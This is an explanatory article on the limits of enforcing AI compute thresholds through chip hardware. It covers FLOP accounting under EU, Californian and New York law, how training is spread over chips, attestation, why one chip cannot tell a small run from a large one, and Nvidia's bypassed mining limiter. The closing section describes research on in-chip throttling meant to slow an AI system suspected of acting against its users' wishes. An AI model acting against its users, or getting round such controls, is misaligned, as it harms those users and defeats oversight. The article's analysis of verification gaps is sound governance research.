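# Can AI chips tell what they are running? The limits of enforcing compute thresholds in hardware

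## What compute thresholds measure and how training runs use chips

A compute threshold is a total number of arithmetic operations above which an AI model or its developer has extra legal duties. The European Union, California and New York have each put one into law. The unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for fractions. A total in FLOP is easy to confuse with the speed chip makers quote, which is in FLOP per second.

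Legislators chose this measure because models have tended to become more capable as developers used more computation to train them. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the computation used in the largest training runs has grown more than fourfold a year over the past decade. The European Commission, in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), calls training computation an imperfect proxy for capability, but one that developers can estimate fairly easily.

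Developers currently report their own compute figures. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, looked at the European, American and British arrangements and found no independent technical way to check those figures. This is why there is interest in hardware-enabled mechanisms, which are functions built into AI chips (the processors, such as Nvidia's H100, that do the arithmetic) that would report or restrict what the chips do.

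### Counting the operations

A neural network is a very long series of multiplications and additions. Its parameters, or weights, are the numbers that training adjusts. In each training step, the model processes a batch of data (the forward pass), and the software measures how far the output is from the target. The software then works backward through the network to calculate which way to adjust each weight to reduce the error (the backward pass). The full set of these adjustments is called the gradient. The software updates the weights and moves on to the next batch. Inference uses only the forward pass, in which a finished model turns inputs into outputs without changing its weights. A training run is all the computation that produces one model, however many chips it uses and however long it takes. A frontier training run is one of the largest of its day.

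Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For these models a short formula gives the size of the run:

C ≈ 6ND

Here C is the total in FLOP, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. For each token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition in the forward pass, and the backward pass takes about twice as many operations, which brings the total to about 6. Training a hypothetical model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens would therefore take 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³), or 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is above the European threshold and a little over a third of the Californian one.

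The formula suits large "dense" models, in which every token passes through the whole network. For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, such as those with the common "mixture of experts" design, N has to be the number of parameters used per token.

Developers can also estimate compute from the hardware used. The European Commission accepts an estimate that multiplies the number of chips, the seconds they were used, each chip's peak speed and the average fraction of that peak they reached. In one of its worked examples, a model took 370,000 chip-hours on H100s. At a peak of 989 trillion operations a second and 50% utilisation, that is about 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. On the same assumptions, the hypothetical model above would need about 20 million chip-hours. This method requires information about every chip used in training, while the first requires information about the model,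 and the developer normally has both. The Commission requires only that the estimate be accurate to within 30%.

### The thresholds now in law

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its cumulative training computation exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. The provider must then evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The European Commission can change the threshold, but it was still 10²⁵ FLOP in the text consolidated on 27 July 2026, which appears on the Commission's *Article 51* page. A provider may argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite exceeding the threshold, and the Commission may designate a model below the threshold that it judges equally capable.

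Providers must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the compute threshold, or of learning that they will cross it. The Commission therefore expects them to estimate their total compute before the main training run begins. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission set 2 August 2026 as the date it would start enforcing them with fines.

California's threshold is ten times higher. Governor Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025 (Morrison Foerster, *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation TFAIA SB 53*, 2025), and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The law defines a "frontier model" as a broadly trained, general-purpose model that took more than 10²⁶ "integer or floating-point operations" to train (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Anyone who has begun training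 such a model must publish a transparency report when releasing it and must report serious safety incidents. Heavier duties, such as publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risk, apply only to developers whose annual revenue, including that of affiliates, is above $500 million. Even an exact count of operations would therefore not be enough to establish that a developer has these heavier duties.

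New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act now uses the same definition. The original version also had a cost test for models, which the legislature dropped when it aligned the law with California's, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains. The governor signed the amended law on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

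An earlier American rule, Executive Order 14110, was issued in October 2023 and revoked in January 2025. It required developers to report any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the figure both state laws use. It also set a hardware threshold, which Ansari gives as clusters (groups of linked chips) capable of more than 10²⁰ operations a second, with network links above 100 gigabits a second. A cluster capable of exactly 10²⁰ operations a second would need at least eleven and a half days to perform 10²⁶ operations.

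### What goes into the total

All of these laws add up computation over a model's history, so a developer cannot stay under the limit by splitting training into stages. The European Commission treats a model's life as starting with the large initial training run, called pre-training, and counts anything the same provider does to it later, before or after release, as part of the same model. California's clause covers the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications". The New York State Senate's bill, the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeats it almost word for word. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, more specialised set of data. In reinforcement learning, the model generates answers, software or people score them, and further training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

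This is more complicated when one company modifies another's model. In Europe, the modifying company becomes a provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the original training computation. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes this as a high bar. A company that cannot know or estimate the original figure may use a fixed threshold instead. For models already in the systemic-risk class, Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* gives this threshold as a third of 10²⁵ FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴. The American clauses don't set a fraction. On a plain reading, a developer who fine-tunes another company's model has to add the original training run to its own total, but neither statute states this explicitly.

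The European Commission's guidance is the most detailed, and under it the legal total depends on more than the arithmetic that chips perform. As a general rule, a provider should count all computation that contributes to the model's capabilities. Suppose a developer uses a model to generate training examples and keeps them private. Generating them is inference, but it counts toward the total, even for examples the developer discards. If the developer generates 100 examples and keeps 10, the computation for all 100 counts. If the developer makes the examples public, the computation used to generate them does not count, even though the chips did the same work.

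Other exclusions have the opposite effect, making the legal count lower than the number of operations the chips perform. Developers often discard intermediate results during training to save memory and recalculate them later, and the provider may leave out these repeated operations. The provider may also leave out tests of the finished model, failed experiments, and the training of a larger "parent" model whose outputs a smaller one learns to imitate (distillation). Operations count equally whatever their numerical precision. Even a meter that recorded every chip operation without error would give a different number from the legal one, and someone would have to explain what each piece of work was for.

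California's SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the law's definition by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. According to the text that AGORA reproduces, the department must consider, among other things, whether outsiders can verify that a given model or developer is covered.

### How a run is spread over many chips

At half its peak speed, a single H100 would take about 2,300 years to train the hypothetical 400-billion-parameter model, while 16,384 of them would take 51 days. Frontier developers use far more chips, and O'Gara and colleagues give more than 100,000 H100s as an example. Training can be divided among this many chips in two ways, and large runs combine them.

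In data parallelism, many copies of the model train at the same time, each on its own portion of the batch. Each copy runs the forward and backward passes to compute a gradient. The copies then exchange gradients over the interconnect, the links that carry data between chips, and average them. With K copies, the average is (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_K) / K. Every copy applies this average to the same weights, so the copies are identical when the next step starts. Apart from rounding, the result matches what one enormous chip would have computed from the whole batch. The exchange happens at every step, often every few seconds, for weeks.

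Data parallelism alone fails once the model outgrows a chip's memory. At two bytes per parameter, 400 billion parameters take up 800 gigabytes, and a standard H100 holds 80. Training also stores the gradient and running averages that steady the updates, which commonly raises the total to around 16 bytes per parameter, or 6.4 terabytes here. Sharding solves this by splitting one model across multiple chips. Some schemes give each chip a few of the network's layers, so data passes from one chip to the next. Others divide the large tables of weights inside each layer among chips, which must then combine partial results many times in every pass. Engineers usually keep this heavy traffic within a single server or a tightly linked group of servers, where the links are fastest.

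The 16,384 chips in the example could hold 128 copies of the model, each sharded across 128 chips. Each chip would then store about 50 gigabytes of the model's data and perform about 2.2 × 10²¹ operations over the 51 days, roughly 1/4,500 of the European threshold. The size of the whole run can't be worked out from one chip's share of the work. Sharding doesn't show that the chips are training a model either, because a model too large for one chip must also be sharded for inference.

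### Firmware, the host and attestation

An AI chip sits in a server alongside a host computer, an ordinary processor that runs the operating system. The host's software loads programs onto the chip, sends it data, starts each piece of work and collects the results. Whoever controls that software supplies the workload, meaning the program and the data it works on.

Firmware is the low-level software on the chip itself, beneath anything a user installs. It starts the chip, manages clock speed and power, and collects telemetry (readings of the chip's power draw, temperature, memory use and so on). On recent data-centre chips, the manufacturer signs the firmware cryptographically, and the chip will not load a version without a valid signature. But the telemetry usually leaves the chip through the host, and anyone who controls the host can alter or withhold it.

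Attestation is a partial remedy. The manufacturer places a secret key inside the chip and publishes a certificate for the matching public key. A verifier, who may be a regulator, a foreign state or an inspector, sends the chip a fresh random number. Circuits on the chip compute a fingerprint of the loaded firmware, combine it with the random number and sign the result with the secret key. The verifier checks the signature against the certificate and the fingerprint against a list of approved versions. The random number shows that the response is not a replay of an earlier one. If everything matches, the verifier knows that a genuine chip with known firmware produced the response, even though it passed through an untrusted host. The response covers the workload only if the firmware also measures the workload and that measurement is included in what is signed.

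How much a verifier can trust the evidence depends on which parts of this arrangement the party being verified controls. A cooperative operator runs the chips and does not want to mislead anyone, so its logs and telemetry may contain mistakes but not deliberate falsehoods. Today's system of self-reported compute totals relies on operators being cooperative.

A cloud tenant rents chips in a data centre run by another company. The tenant chooses the program, the data and often the operating system, and can write software that deliberately behaves oddly. The cloud company keeps control of the firmware, network switches, power meters and billing records, so it can provide evidence of how the chips were used. The same developer may be a tenant in one data centre and the owner of another.

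An operator that controls the whole machine, such as a government or a company with its own data centre, is the hardest party to check. It can rewrite the host's software, rewire the network, feed false readings to a meter and open the chip's casing with laboratory tools. A verifier can then rely only on what the chip protects with its own keys and what inspectors observe directly. Ansari groups adversaries by their resources into commercial, non-state and nation-state actors. He doubts that hardware could ever resist all tampering, and argues for a standard closer to that of the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose nuclear inspectors rely on seals that show whether they have been broken.

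## Two training runs that look alike to one chip

Suppose that an AI chip had perfect counters, that nobody could tamper with its firmware, and that its signed reports always reached the verifier. The verifier would then have an exact account of one chip's work. A compute threshold applies to a whole model, though, and the model's total is a sum over every chip that helped to train it:

C = c₁ + c₂ + … + cₘ

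Here m is the number of chips, and each term is the number of operations one chip performed over the whole run. A chip can measure its own term, but the other terms and m depend on what happened on other machines.

A rule running on a single chip can use only what the chip can measure during a job: the operations it performs, the programs it executes, the contents of its memory, the data crossing its links, and the time of each. Call this the local record. The rule takes the local record as input and outputs "above the threshold" or "below". Suppose two training runs, one on each side of the threshold, produce the same local record on a chip. The rule gives the same output for both, so it misclassifies one of them. A better classifier would not help, because the record doesn't contain the information needed to tell the runs apart. Randomizing the output would not help either. If the rule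 outputs "above" with probability p, it is wrong about the run below the threshold with probability p and wrong about the run above it with probability 1 − p, so the two error rates always add up to 1.

The argument matters in practice only if such pairs of runs exist, or if real runs come close to them.

### A run on 64 chips and a run on 28,936

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, a proposal for checking rules on AI training by monitoring chips, puts the peak speed of an H100 at about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Lockwood, in *Llama 3.1*, reproduces figures from a talk by Pavan Balaji on Meta's infrastructure, in which each chip training the Llama 3.1 model managed between 380 and 430 trillion operations a second. That is about 40% of the peak. At this rate, one chip running for 100 days performs

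10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 100 × 86,400 ≈ 3.5 × 10²¹ FLOP

A run on 64 such chips reaches about 2.2 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly 1/45 of the European threshold. Reaching the Californian threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP in the same time takes 3,617 eight-chip servers, or 28,936 chips. Each chip's own operation count is the same in both runs.

Capping each chip's operations would not solve the problem. To stop the 28,936-chip run at 10²⁶ operations, the cap would have to stop each chip at 3.5 × 10²¹, which would also stop the 64-chip run on the same day. A cap of 10²⁵ operations per chip would never take effect, because a single chip would need almost 800 years to reach it. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose per-chip caps as one part of a system for pausing AI development. They acknowledge that developers could get around the caps by splitting a large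 run into smaller ones, and they call for verification coordinated across systems.

Two chips' local records can be identical only if their counts match and they do the same work in the same order. Suppose each eight-chip server holds a complete copy of a 20-billion-parameter model. At every step, each server processes 131,072 tokens in about five seconds and computes a gradient. The servers then average their gradients and update their weights. A chip in the 64-chip run and a chip in the 28,936-chip run execute the same programs on matrices of the same size, use the same amount of memory and draw about the same power.

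The averaging is the one part of the step that involves the rest of the cluster. A common method arranges n servers in a ring, each with a gradient of G bytes. Every server cuts its gradient into n equal pieces. In each round it sends one piece to the next server, which adds the piece to its own. After n − 1 rounds, each server holds the finished sum for one piece. Another n − 1 rounds carry the finished pieces around the ring until every server has all of them. Each server has by then sent 2(n − 1) pieces of G/n bytes, so

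traffic sent per server per step = 2(n − 1)/n × G

| Servers (n) | Chips | Total after 100 days (FLOP) | Sent per server per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 64 | 2.2 × 10²³ | 1.75G |
| 64 | 512 | 1.8 × 10²⁴ | 1.97G |
| 362 | 2,896 | 1.0 × 10²⁵ | 1.994G |
| 3,617 | 28,936 | 1.0 × 10²⁶ | 1.999G |

The large run uses 452 times as many servers as the small one, but each server sends only 14% more data. The amount sent per server differs by about a quarter of one percent between runs at the European and Californian thresholds. G also depends on the model, so a 64-chip run with a 23-billion-parameter model would send about as much per server as the 28,936-chip run does with a 20-billion-parameter model.

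The volume of traffic is therefore a poor guide, but a monitor on the link could notice how the traffic is divided. In a plain ring, the small run exchanges 14 large pieces per step and the large run 7,232 small ones. Communication software can obscure this difference because it usually cuts messages into chunks. In large clusters, it also often replaces the ring with a tree, in which each server exchanges data with only a few others, however large the cluster is. So the pattern depends on the averaging method as well as the number of servers.

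### Hints of scale in real runs

Nobody would train a frontier model in the way just described. By the formula C ≈ 6ND, a model with 20 billion parameters would need about 830 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. The Chinese company Moonshot AI trained its language model Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens, according to the *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025). At 131,072 tokens per server, the 3,617 servers would also process 474 million tokens at each step, seven times Kimi K2's batch. A developer with that many chips would train a much larger model, which would not fit on one server. Its chips would then leave a different local record from those in a typical small run, and that record would contain several hints about the size of the run.

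One hint is the size of the matrices. Larger models generally have wider layers, and a chip can record the dimensions of every multiplication. These dimensions give some indication of N, the number of parameters, but none of D, the number of training tokens. A speed test of a very large model uses the same matrices as its full training run but may last only an hour. Even N can mislead for mixture-of-experts models. Kimi K2 has 54% more parameters than DeepSeek-V3 and so needs more memory, but it uses 13% fewer parameters per token and so does less arithmetic for each one.

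The way a model is split across chips gives a lower bound on the size of the cluster. If a chip holds 1/128 of a model, 127 others must normally hold the rest. But the split doesn't reveal how many copies of the model are training in parallel. In the figures that Lockwood reproduces, Llama 3.1 was split 8 ways within layers and 16 ways between them, so each copy took 128 chips whether the run used 8,192 or 16,384. An Nvidia benchmark recipe for the 405-billion-parameter version likewise keeps 72 chips per copy whether the job uses 576, 1,152 or 2,304.

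Kimi K2's engineers designed for this uniformity. One copy of the model occupies 256 chips, and the training software runs on any multiple of 256. The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* explains that the team can therefore use the same configuration for small and large experiments, which speeds up research. Lockwood, in *Kimi K2.5*, quotes the report on the next version of the model, which describes the same arrangement. At the speed assumed above, one group of 256 chips would perform about 8.8 × 10²³ FLOP in 100 days. In the same time, twelve groups would cross the European threshold and 114 would cross the Californian one, with the model split across each group's chips in the same way.

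Memory use can still differ between small and large jobs, because copies of the model can split the running averages and related data kept for updates among themselves. For the previous section's hypothetical 400-billion-parameter model, this data takes up about 37 gigabytes per chip with one copy, 0.6 with 64 copies and 0.3 with 128. Like ring traffic, memory use separates one copy from many but stops being useful once the totals become large. Kimi K2's software can weaken this signal further by moving part of the data to the host's memory when the team trains on few chips, so that each chip holds about 30 gigabytes of weights, gradients and update data whatever the size of the job.

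Timing is a more sensitive measure. Both Llama 3.1 clusters processed batches of 16 million tokens, so doubling the number of chips halved each chip's work per step. From the reported speeds, a step should take about 11 seconds on 8,192 chips and 6 seconds on 16,384. Each chip also slowed from 430 to 400 trillion operations a second, plausibly because coordinating more chips takes more time. However, developers choose the batch size, and a small run with a small batch also has short steps. Each chip's speed also changed for reasons unrelated to the number of chips, dropping to 380 trillion operations a second when the 16,384-chip cluster used a different way of dividing long texts.

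These hints correlate with the total because developers have practical reasons to match the model, the batch and the cluster to one another, but none of them determines the number of copies or days. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes a secure processor placed beside each chip to monitor its work. It says the processor could probably infer a good deal from power use, memory use and communication patterns, but that a check based on typical patterns will produce both false alarms and misses.

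### What a chip measures and what software declares

The training software might be a much simpler source of information for the chip, since it needs the number of chips in the job. Before the first training step, a launching program gives each process its own number and the total number of processes. This total is stored in the server's memory, where firmware with enough access could read it, sign it and include it in an attestation report.

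The signature would prove that the number was in memory, but not that it was correct. In Nvidia's recipe, the operator declares the number of servers by typing it into the command that starts the job. The chip measures other things itself. Ansari lists the quantities that counters on the H100 already track, including operations, instructions, memory accesses, power and the data crossing the chip's links. These readings don't depend on what the operator says about the job. But the number of chips in the cluster, the name of the project and the purpose of the work all come from the host.

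If the operator is cooperative, the declared number may be all a verifier needs; otherwise, the verifier has to check it against something outside the chip. The host and the network equipment are of limited help because, as O'Gara and colleagues point out, each provides direct information only about its own connections.

A developer can make false declarations about the kind of work it is running as well as its size. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* gives the example of a developer with its own data centre who claims to use 80% of it for inference and 20% for training, but uses all of it for one large training run. Another developer might describe the successive parts of one run as several unrelated runs. Every chip's count and even the size of the cluster could then be accurate, and only the statement about which jobs belong together would be false.

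The same paper lists the number of chips involved among the things its monitoring system could measure or infer. This seems to contradict the argument about single chips, but in the paper's detailed design for counting operations, the secure processors communicate with one another. Each attaches its log to the data it sends, and the receiving processor merges that log with its own.

The logs must keep a separate entry for every chip, because running totals would count some work twice. In the paper's example, one chip performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to another, which performs 1,000 and returns its result with a total of 3,000. If the first chip added this total to its own 2,000, it would report 5,000 operations instead of 3,000. Even chips with perfect counters therefore need a trustworthy way to identify one another and combine their records.

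### Earlier training

Identifying every chip in a cluster would still not reveal work done before the cluster started. During training, developers regularly save checkpoints, which are files containing the current weights and usually the data needed to continue updating them. They can load a checkpoint later on the same chips or different ones. The chips then receive a large set of numbers and start computing, just as they do when a new run begins with random numbers.

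Suppose a model has already taken 9.98 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. The developer loads its checkpoint onto 64 chips and trains for another 100 days, adding 2.2 × 10²³ FLOP. The total is now just above 10²⁶, and the model counts as a frontier model under California's law. If the same 64 chips had started from random weights, the total would be 2.2 × 10²³. When they start from the checkpoint, a verifier could identify all 64 chips and know the exact FLOP count on each, and still miss more than 99% of the total.

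Random starting weights follow a simple statistical distribution, which training gradually distorts, and a trained model makes smaller errors on its first batch than an untrained one. Firmware that could read the weights or the error would therefore have good evidence that the model had already been trained. Estimating how much training it had received is much harder, because the error also depends on the model's design, the quality of its data and how closely the new data resemble the old.

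Resuming from a checkpoint is also normal. Chips in large clusters fail often, so operators replace them during a run and continue training from the last checkpoint. In a 100-day run, a replacement chip installed on day 60 has only the last 40 days in its counters. A rule that treated every resumed job as suspicious would flag most long runs, including small ones.

A verifier can recover the missing history only if someone recorded it at the time. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes that each secure processor attach a "receipt" to its results, stating how much computation produced them. A verifier could then trace the receipts back to the random starting weights and add them up. This fails if a checkpoint arrives without receipts, for example from older chips or another company. For data from outside, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*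 suggests either having an auditor explain where the data came from, which the chips cannot measure, or enforcing a long delay before the chips can use the data.

Ansari, following Pistillo and Villalobos, lists fine-tuning existing models as one of four known gaps in compute thresholds. Laws that count the compute used for later modifications narrow this gap only if whoever adds up the total knows how much compute went into earlier training.

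### The objection that real runs always differ

An engineer might object that the argument depends on two runs leaving identical local records, which never happens. Chips vary slightly, networks have delays, and the data differ from run to run. With enough measurements, a classifier might find a difference between small and large runs that a person would overlook.

Some pairs do match, apart from such noise. Suppose two runs use the same code, data and chips, but one stops after 90 days and the other after 110. If the total compute reaches the threshold on day 100, only the longer run crosses it, yet a chip's records for the first 90 days are the same in both. In the longer run the chip's counter keeps rising, but nothing in the chip's work changes on day 100. To identify that day, a rule needs data on how many other chips are counting at the same time and how much training the model had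 at the start.

For runs that merely resemble each other, there is a statistical version of the argument. Let d be the total variation distance between the local records of small runs and those of large runs. It is 0 if both kinds of run produce every record equally often, and 1 if no record ever comes from both. For any rule that uses only the local record,

false alarm rate + miss rate ≥ 1 − d

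If d is 0, the rule does no better than guessing, as in the exact argument. If d is 0.9, the two error rates could in principle add up to as little as 0.1. The engineer is right that d is above zero in practice. Classifiers that recognise training from telemetry, such as the one in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026), depend on similar differences, but between training and other work rather than between two training runs.

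The value of d depends on which runs are compared. It may be close to 1 for an ordinary fine-tuning job on 64 chips and a frontier run on 28,936, because the models are so different. But enforcing a legal threshold also requires distinguishing runs just below it from runs just above it. At the same speed and over the same 100 days, about 26,000 chips perform 0.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP and about 31,800 perform 1.1 × 10²⁶. Both runs could train the same model with the same split, and with ring averaging the traffic per server would differ by less than 0.01%.

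The value of d also depends on the habits of the developers whose runs were compared. If they change their model design or batch size, a rule based on older runs may stop working even if nobody tries to evade it. An operator who wants to evade the rule has a reason to look for records that small and large runs share.

Checking more chips doesn't remove these errors. In data parallelism, chips that hold the same part of the model do nearly identical work, so a rule that misclassifies one is likely to misclassify thousands. If the verifier knew that their reports came from the same run, it could add up the counts and would hardly need the classifier.

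### The four facts

The sum at the start of this section left out earlier training and assumed that all the work on each chip belonged to the run. A fuller version is

C = E + c₁ + c₂ + … + cₘ

where E is the computation that went into the model before the current run, and each c now includes only operations that count toward the model's total. To decide whether a model is above a threshold, a verifier needs four facts:

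1. The kind of work. A chip may be training a model, running one, or doing something unrelated. Shavit notes that the same chips run climate models, and that there is no straightforward way to tell such jobs from training. Under the European rules the purpose matters as well, since some inference counts toward a model's total.
2. The amount of work done on this chip. A counter on the chip can supply this directly, provided that the verifier can trust the counter and the report.
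3. The other chips in the same run. A chip's share of the weights shows at most that some others exist. As Shavit observes, a verifier with one share knows neither the contents of the others nor how many there are.
4. The model's earlier training. The current chips may have had no part in it, so this fact has to come from records made at the time, or from the developer.

These facts can come from different sources and call for different techniques. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists detecting large training runs and classifying workloads as separate research questions. O'Gara and colleagues also treat counting operations, classifying workloads and verifying the make-up of a cluster as different tasks, and they warn that without the last of these an operator could report only some of its chips. A mechanism for enforcing a threshold may establish one of the four facts and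 still rely on the operator, a cloud company or an inspector for the other three.

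## Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining

Of the four facts, measurements on a single chip are most likely to reveal the kind of work. In 2021 Nvidia began selling gaming graphics cards with a feature called Lite Hash Rate, which detected Ethereum mining and ran it at about half speed. Longview Philanthropy, a funder that has offered $2 million to $10 million for research on hardware-enabled mechanisms, cites the feature as a precedent for AI chips, alongside the iPhone hardware meant to block apps from outside Apple's App Store. An iPhone can check whether Apple has approved an app, but owners of graphics cards may run any program they like, so Nvidia had to detect mining from the work itself.

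### The shortage of gaming cards

Ethereum is a cryptocurrency that relied on mining until September 2022. A miner took the data for the next block of transactions, added a trial number and ran the result through a hash function, which turns any input into a fixed-length output that looks random. If the output fell below a target, the miner earned a payment. Otherwise the miner tried another number. The hash rate is the number of attempts per second.

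Graphics cards are good at mining cryptocurrency, and in early 2021 miners were competing with gamers for a small supply of them. According to PC Gamer's *Nvidia is halving the hash rate of RTX 3060*, Nvidia's new generation appealed to miners because it mined about 70% faster at a much lower cost. Some people also worried that miners would link up large numbers of the cheaper cards.

The RTX 3060, one of those cheaper cards, went on sale on 25 February 2021. A week earlier, Nvidia had announced that the card's launch driver would limit mining, as reported in bit-tech's *Nvidia GeForce RTX 3060 hash rate halved in launch driver* (2021). NVIDIA's *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* announced a cut of around 50% in the card's mining speed and a separate line of cards for miners. The mining cards had no display outputs, so miners could pack them more densely, and they ran at lower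 peak voltages and frequencies to save power. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Limits RTX 3060 Hash Rate* described the mining cards as an incentive for miners and the limiter as a deterrent.

Nvidia extended the limit to three more models in May, according to The Block's *Nvidia weakens potential hash rate from GeForce chips to discourage miners* (2021). These models had first gone on sale without it, so Nvidia's partners labeled the new boxes "Lite Hash Rate". The dates below come from AnandTech's *NVIDIA To Extend Ethereum Throttle to GeForce RTX 3080*.

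| Card | First release | Version with the new limiter |
|---|---|---|
| RTX 3090 | September 2020 | None |
| RTX 3080 | September 2020 | Late May 2021 |
| RTX 3070 | October 2020 | Late May 2021 |
| RTX 3060 Ti | December 2020 | Late May 2021 |
| RTX 3060 | February 2021, with the first limiter | Mid-May 2021 |

Wuebbling explained in *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers* that the limit did not apply to cards customers already owned. Miners could therefore keep using their existing RTX 3080s at full speed.

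### How the limiter recognised mining

NVIDIA wrote that its drivers detected "specific attributes" of the Ethereum mining algorithm, but did not list them. The algorithm does have a distinctive pattern. Each attempt reads 64 pieces of data, of 128 bytes each, from scattered places in a table that had grown to more than four gigabytes by 2021. There is little arithmetic between the reads, so memory speed sets the pace. The RTX 3060's memory delivers about 360 gigabytes a second, which allows at most

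360 × 10⁹ / (64 × 128) ≈ 44 million attempts per second

A mining card repeats this pattern for days on end, whereas a game keeps changing what it asks of the card.

Miners also could not choose a different algorithm, because other computers on the Ethereum network checked every winning result and rejected any that came from another one. Nvidia therefore had a fixed, public algorithm to recognise.

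The driver, the host software that sends work to the graphics chip, detected the mining. If the limit had existed only there, an owner could have removed it by installing a different driver. TweakTown's *NVIDIA explains 50% crypto mining hash rate drop on GeForce RTX 3060* reported that Bryan Del Rizzo, a public relations director at Nvidia, denied on Twitter that the limit was only a driver setting. He described a secure handshake between the driver, the chip and the card's firmware. AnandTech explains that the firmware on the relabelled cards blocked any driver older than version 466.71, because older drivers lacked the limiter. All of these checks took place within one computer, and a card did not have to contact Nvidia or any other card.

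### How long the limit held

Nvidia itself caused the first failure. In mid-March 2021, about three weeks after the RTX 3060 went on sale, the company admitted that it had released a developer driver containing internal code that removed the limit in some configurations. Users were able to remove the limit almost immediately, according to Digital Trends' *Nvidia just took a big step toward fixing its nightmarish GPU supply*. Checking the driver's signature would not have helped, because a signature shows who issued the software but not whether they meant to release it, and this driver was genuine Nvidia software.

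Nvidia restored the limit with driver 466.27, according to Laptop Mag's *Nvidia limits Ethereum mining for RTX 3060 again*. HotHardware's *Gigabyte GeForce RTX 3060 Lite Hash Rate Cards Bring Relief* gives the version as 466.24 and quotes Nvidia's notice that RTX 3060s shipped from mid-May would require it.

By autumn 2021, independent mining software had restored about 70% of full speed on many of the limited cards. By May 2022, about a year after the relabelled cards went on sale, it had restored full speed on most of the limited cards. Ethereum stopped using mining four months later.

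The limiter still had some effect while miners could only partly bypass it. At half speed, a miner needed two limited cards to match one unrestricted card. At 70%, the miner needed about 1.4. Longview Philanthropy argues that hardware mechanisms do not have to be invulnerable, as long as tampering costs more than the alternatives. Whether it does depends on the type of tampering. Opening a chip's casing costs money for every chip, while software that defeats a limiter costs almost nothing to copy. A mining company with 10,000 cards or an AI developer with a large cluster could install such software as easily as a hobbyist with one card.

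Miners may have been harder to deter than AI developers would be. They were numerous and often anonymous. Nvidia could not inspect their premises or fine them, whereas a regulator dealing with a few large data centres could do both.

### A limit on each card and a limit on a total

Mining suited this kind of rule because every card earns money separately. If one card makes h attempts per second and the whole network makes H, the card's expected share of the payments is h/H. A miner with m such cards expects

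m × h / H

Halving the speed of each card halves the miner's share, however many cards the miner has, as long as the rest of the network stays the same. Nvidia wanted to make each card less attractive to miners, and could do so without knowing how many cards a buyer had or what they had done before.

Slowing each chip, as Nvidia did for mining, would not enforce a compute threshold, because the threshold applies to the total compute a training run uses. If Nvidia had halved the training speed of every chip in the 28,936-chip run described earlier, the run would still reach 10²⁶ FLOP, after 200 days instead of 100, or after 100 days with twice as many chips. The 64-chip run would also take twice as long, even though it stays far below the threshold. A limit on each chip makes all training slower and more expensive. To slow only the runs that cross the threshold, the limiter would need information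 from outside the chip.

Training is also harder to recognise than mining. Miners must run a cryptocurrency's fixed algorithm or its network will reject the result, but developers can change the size of a model's layers, the batch size or the number format. A detector's designers therefore have to anticipate programs that have not been written yet. Nvidia's limiter lasted only about a year, even though it had to detect only one unchanging algorithm.

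### Slowing AI work inside the chip

Newer designs move the limit from the driver into the chip's circuits. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma and Forzani, 2026) proposes controls that would slow an AI system suspected of acting against its users' wishes, without shutting down the whole chip. The paper tests the idea on a simulated Nvidia A100, an older data-centre chip, running language model inference.

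Inference with a language model has two phases. In prefill, the chip processes all the tokens of the prompt together, using large matrix multiplications. In decode, it produces the answer one token at a time and spends much of its time waiting for data from memory. The phases depend on different parts of the chip, so each needs its own controls. The main controls act on the L2 cache, a store of recently used data shared by all the chip's cores. Another acts on the small "shared memory" inside each core. The table shows how much inference slows when a control cuts its resource to one-eighth or, for delay, raises it eightfold.

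| Control | Loss of speed in prefill | Loss of speed in decode |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller L2 cache | 80% | 3% |
| Longer L2 delay | 3% | 80% |
| Fewer L2 responses per second | 66% | 19% |
| Fewer simultaneous accesses to shared memory | 63% | 17% |

A smaller cache hurts prefill because the large multiplications reuse the same data, which the chip then has to fetch again from slower memory. A longer delay has little effect on prefill because the chip has plenty of other calculations to do while it waits, but it affects decode more because the chip has few.

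Each control would need at most about 10,000 extra one-bit storage elements, a negligible addition to a chip of this size. Even the slowest control settles within about 80,000 clock cycles, or roughly 57 microseconds at the A100's speed. Software cannot access the controls, so Ma and Forzani argue that rewriting a program would recover little of the lost speed. They tested programs that already adapt to the available resources, but did not ask anyone to try to defeat the controls. They also assume that an attacker with physical access to the chip cannot alter its circuits.

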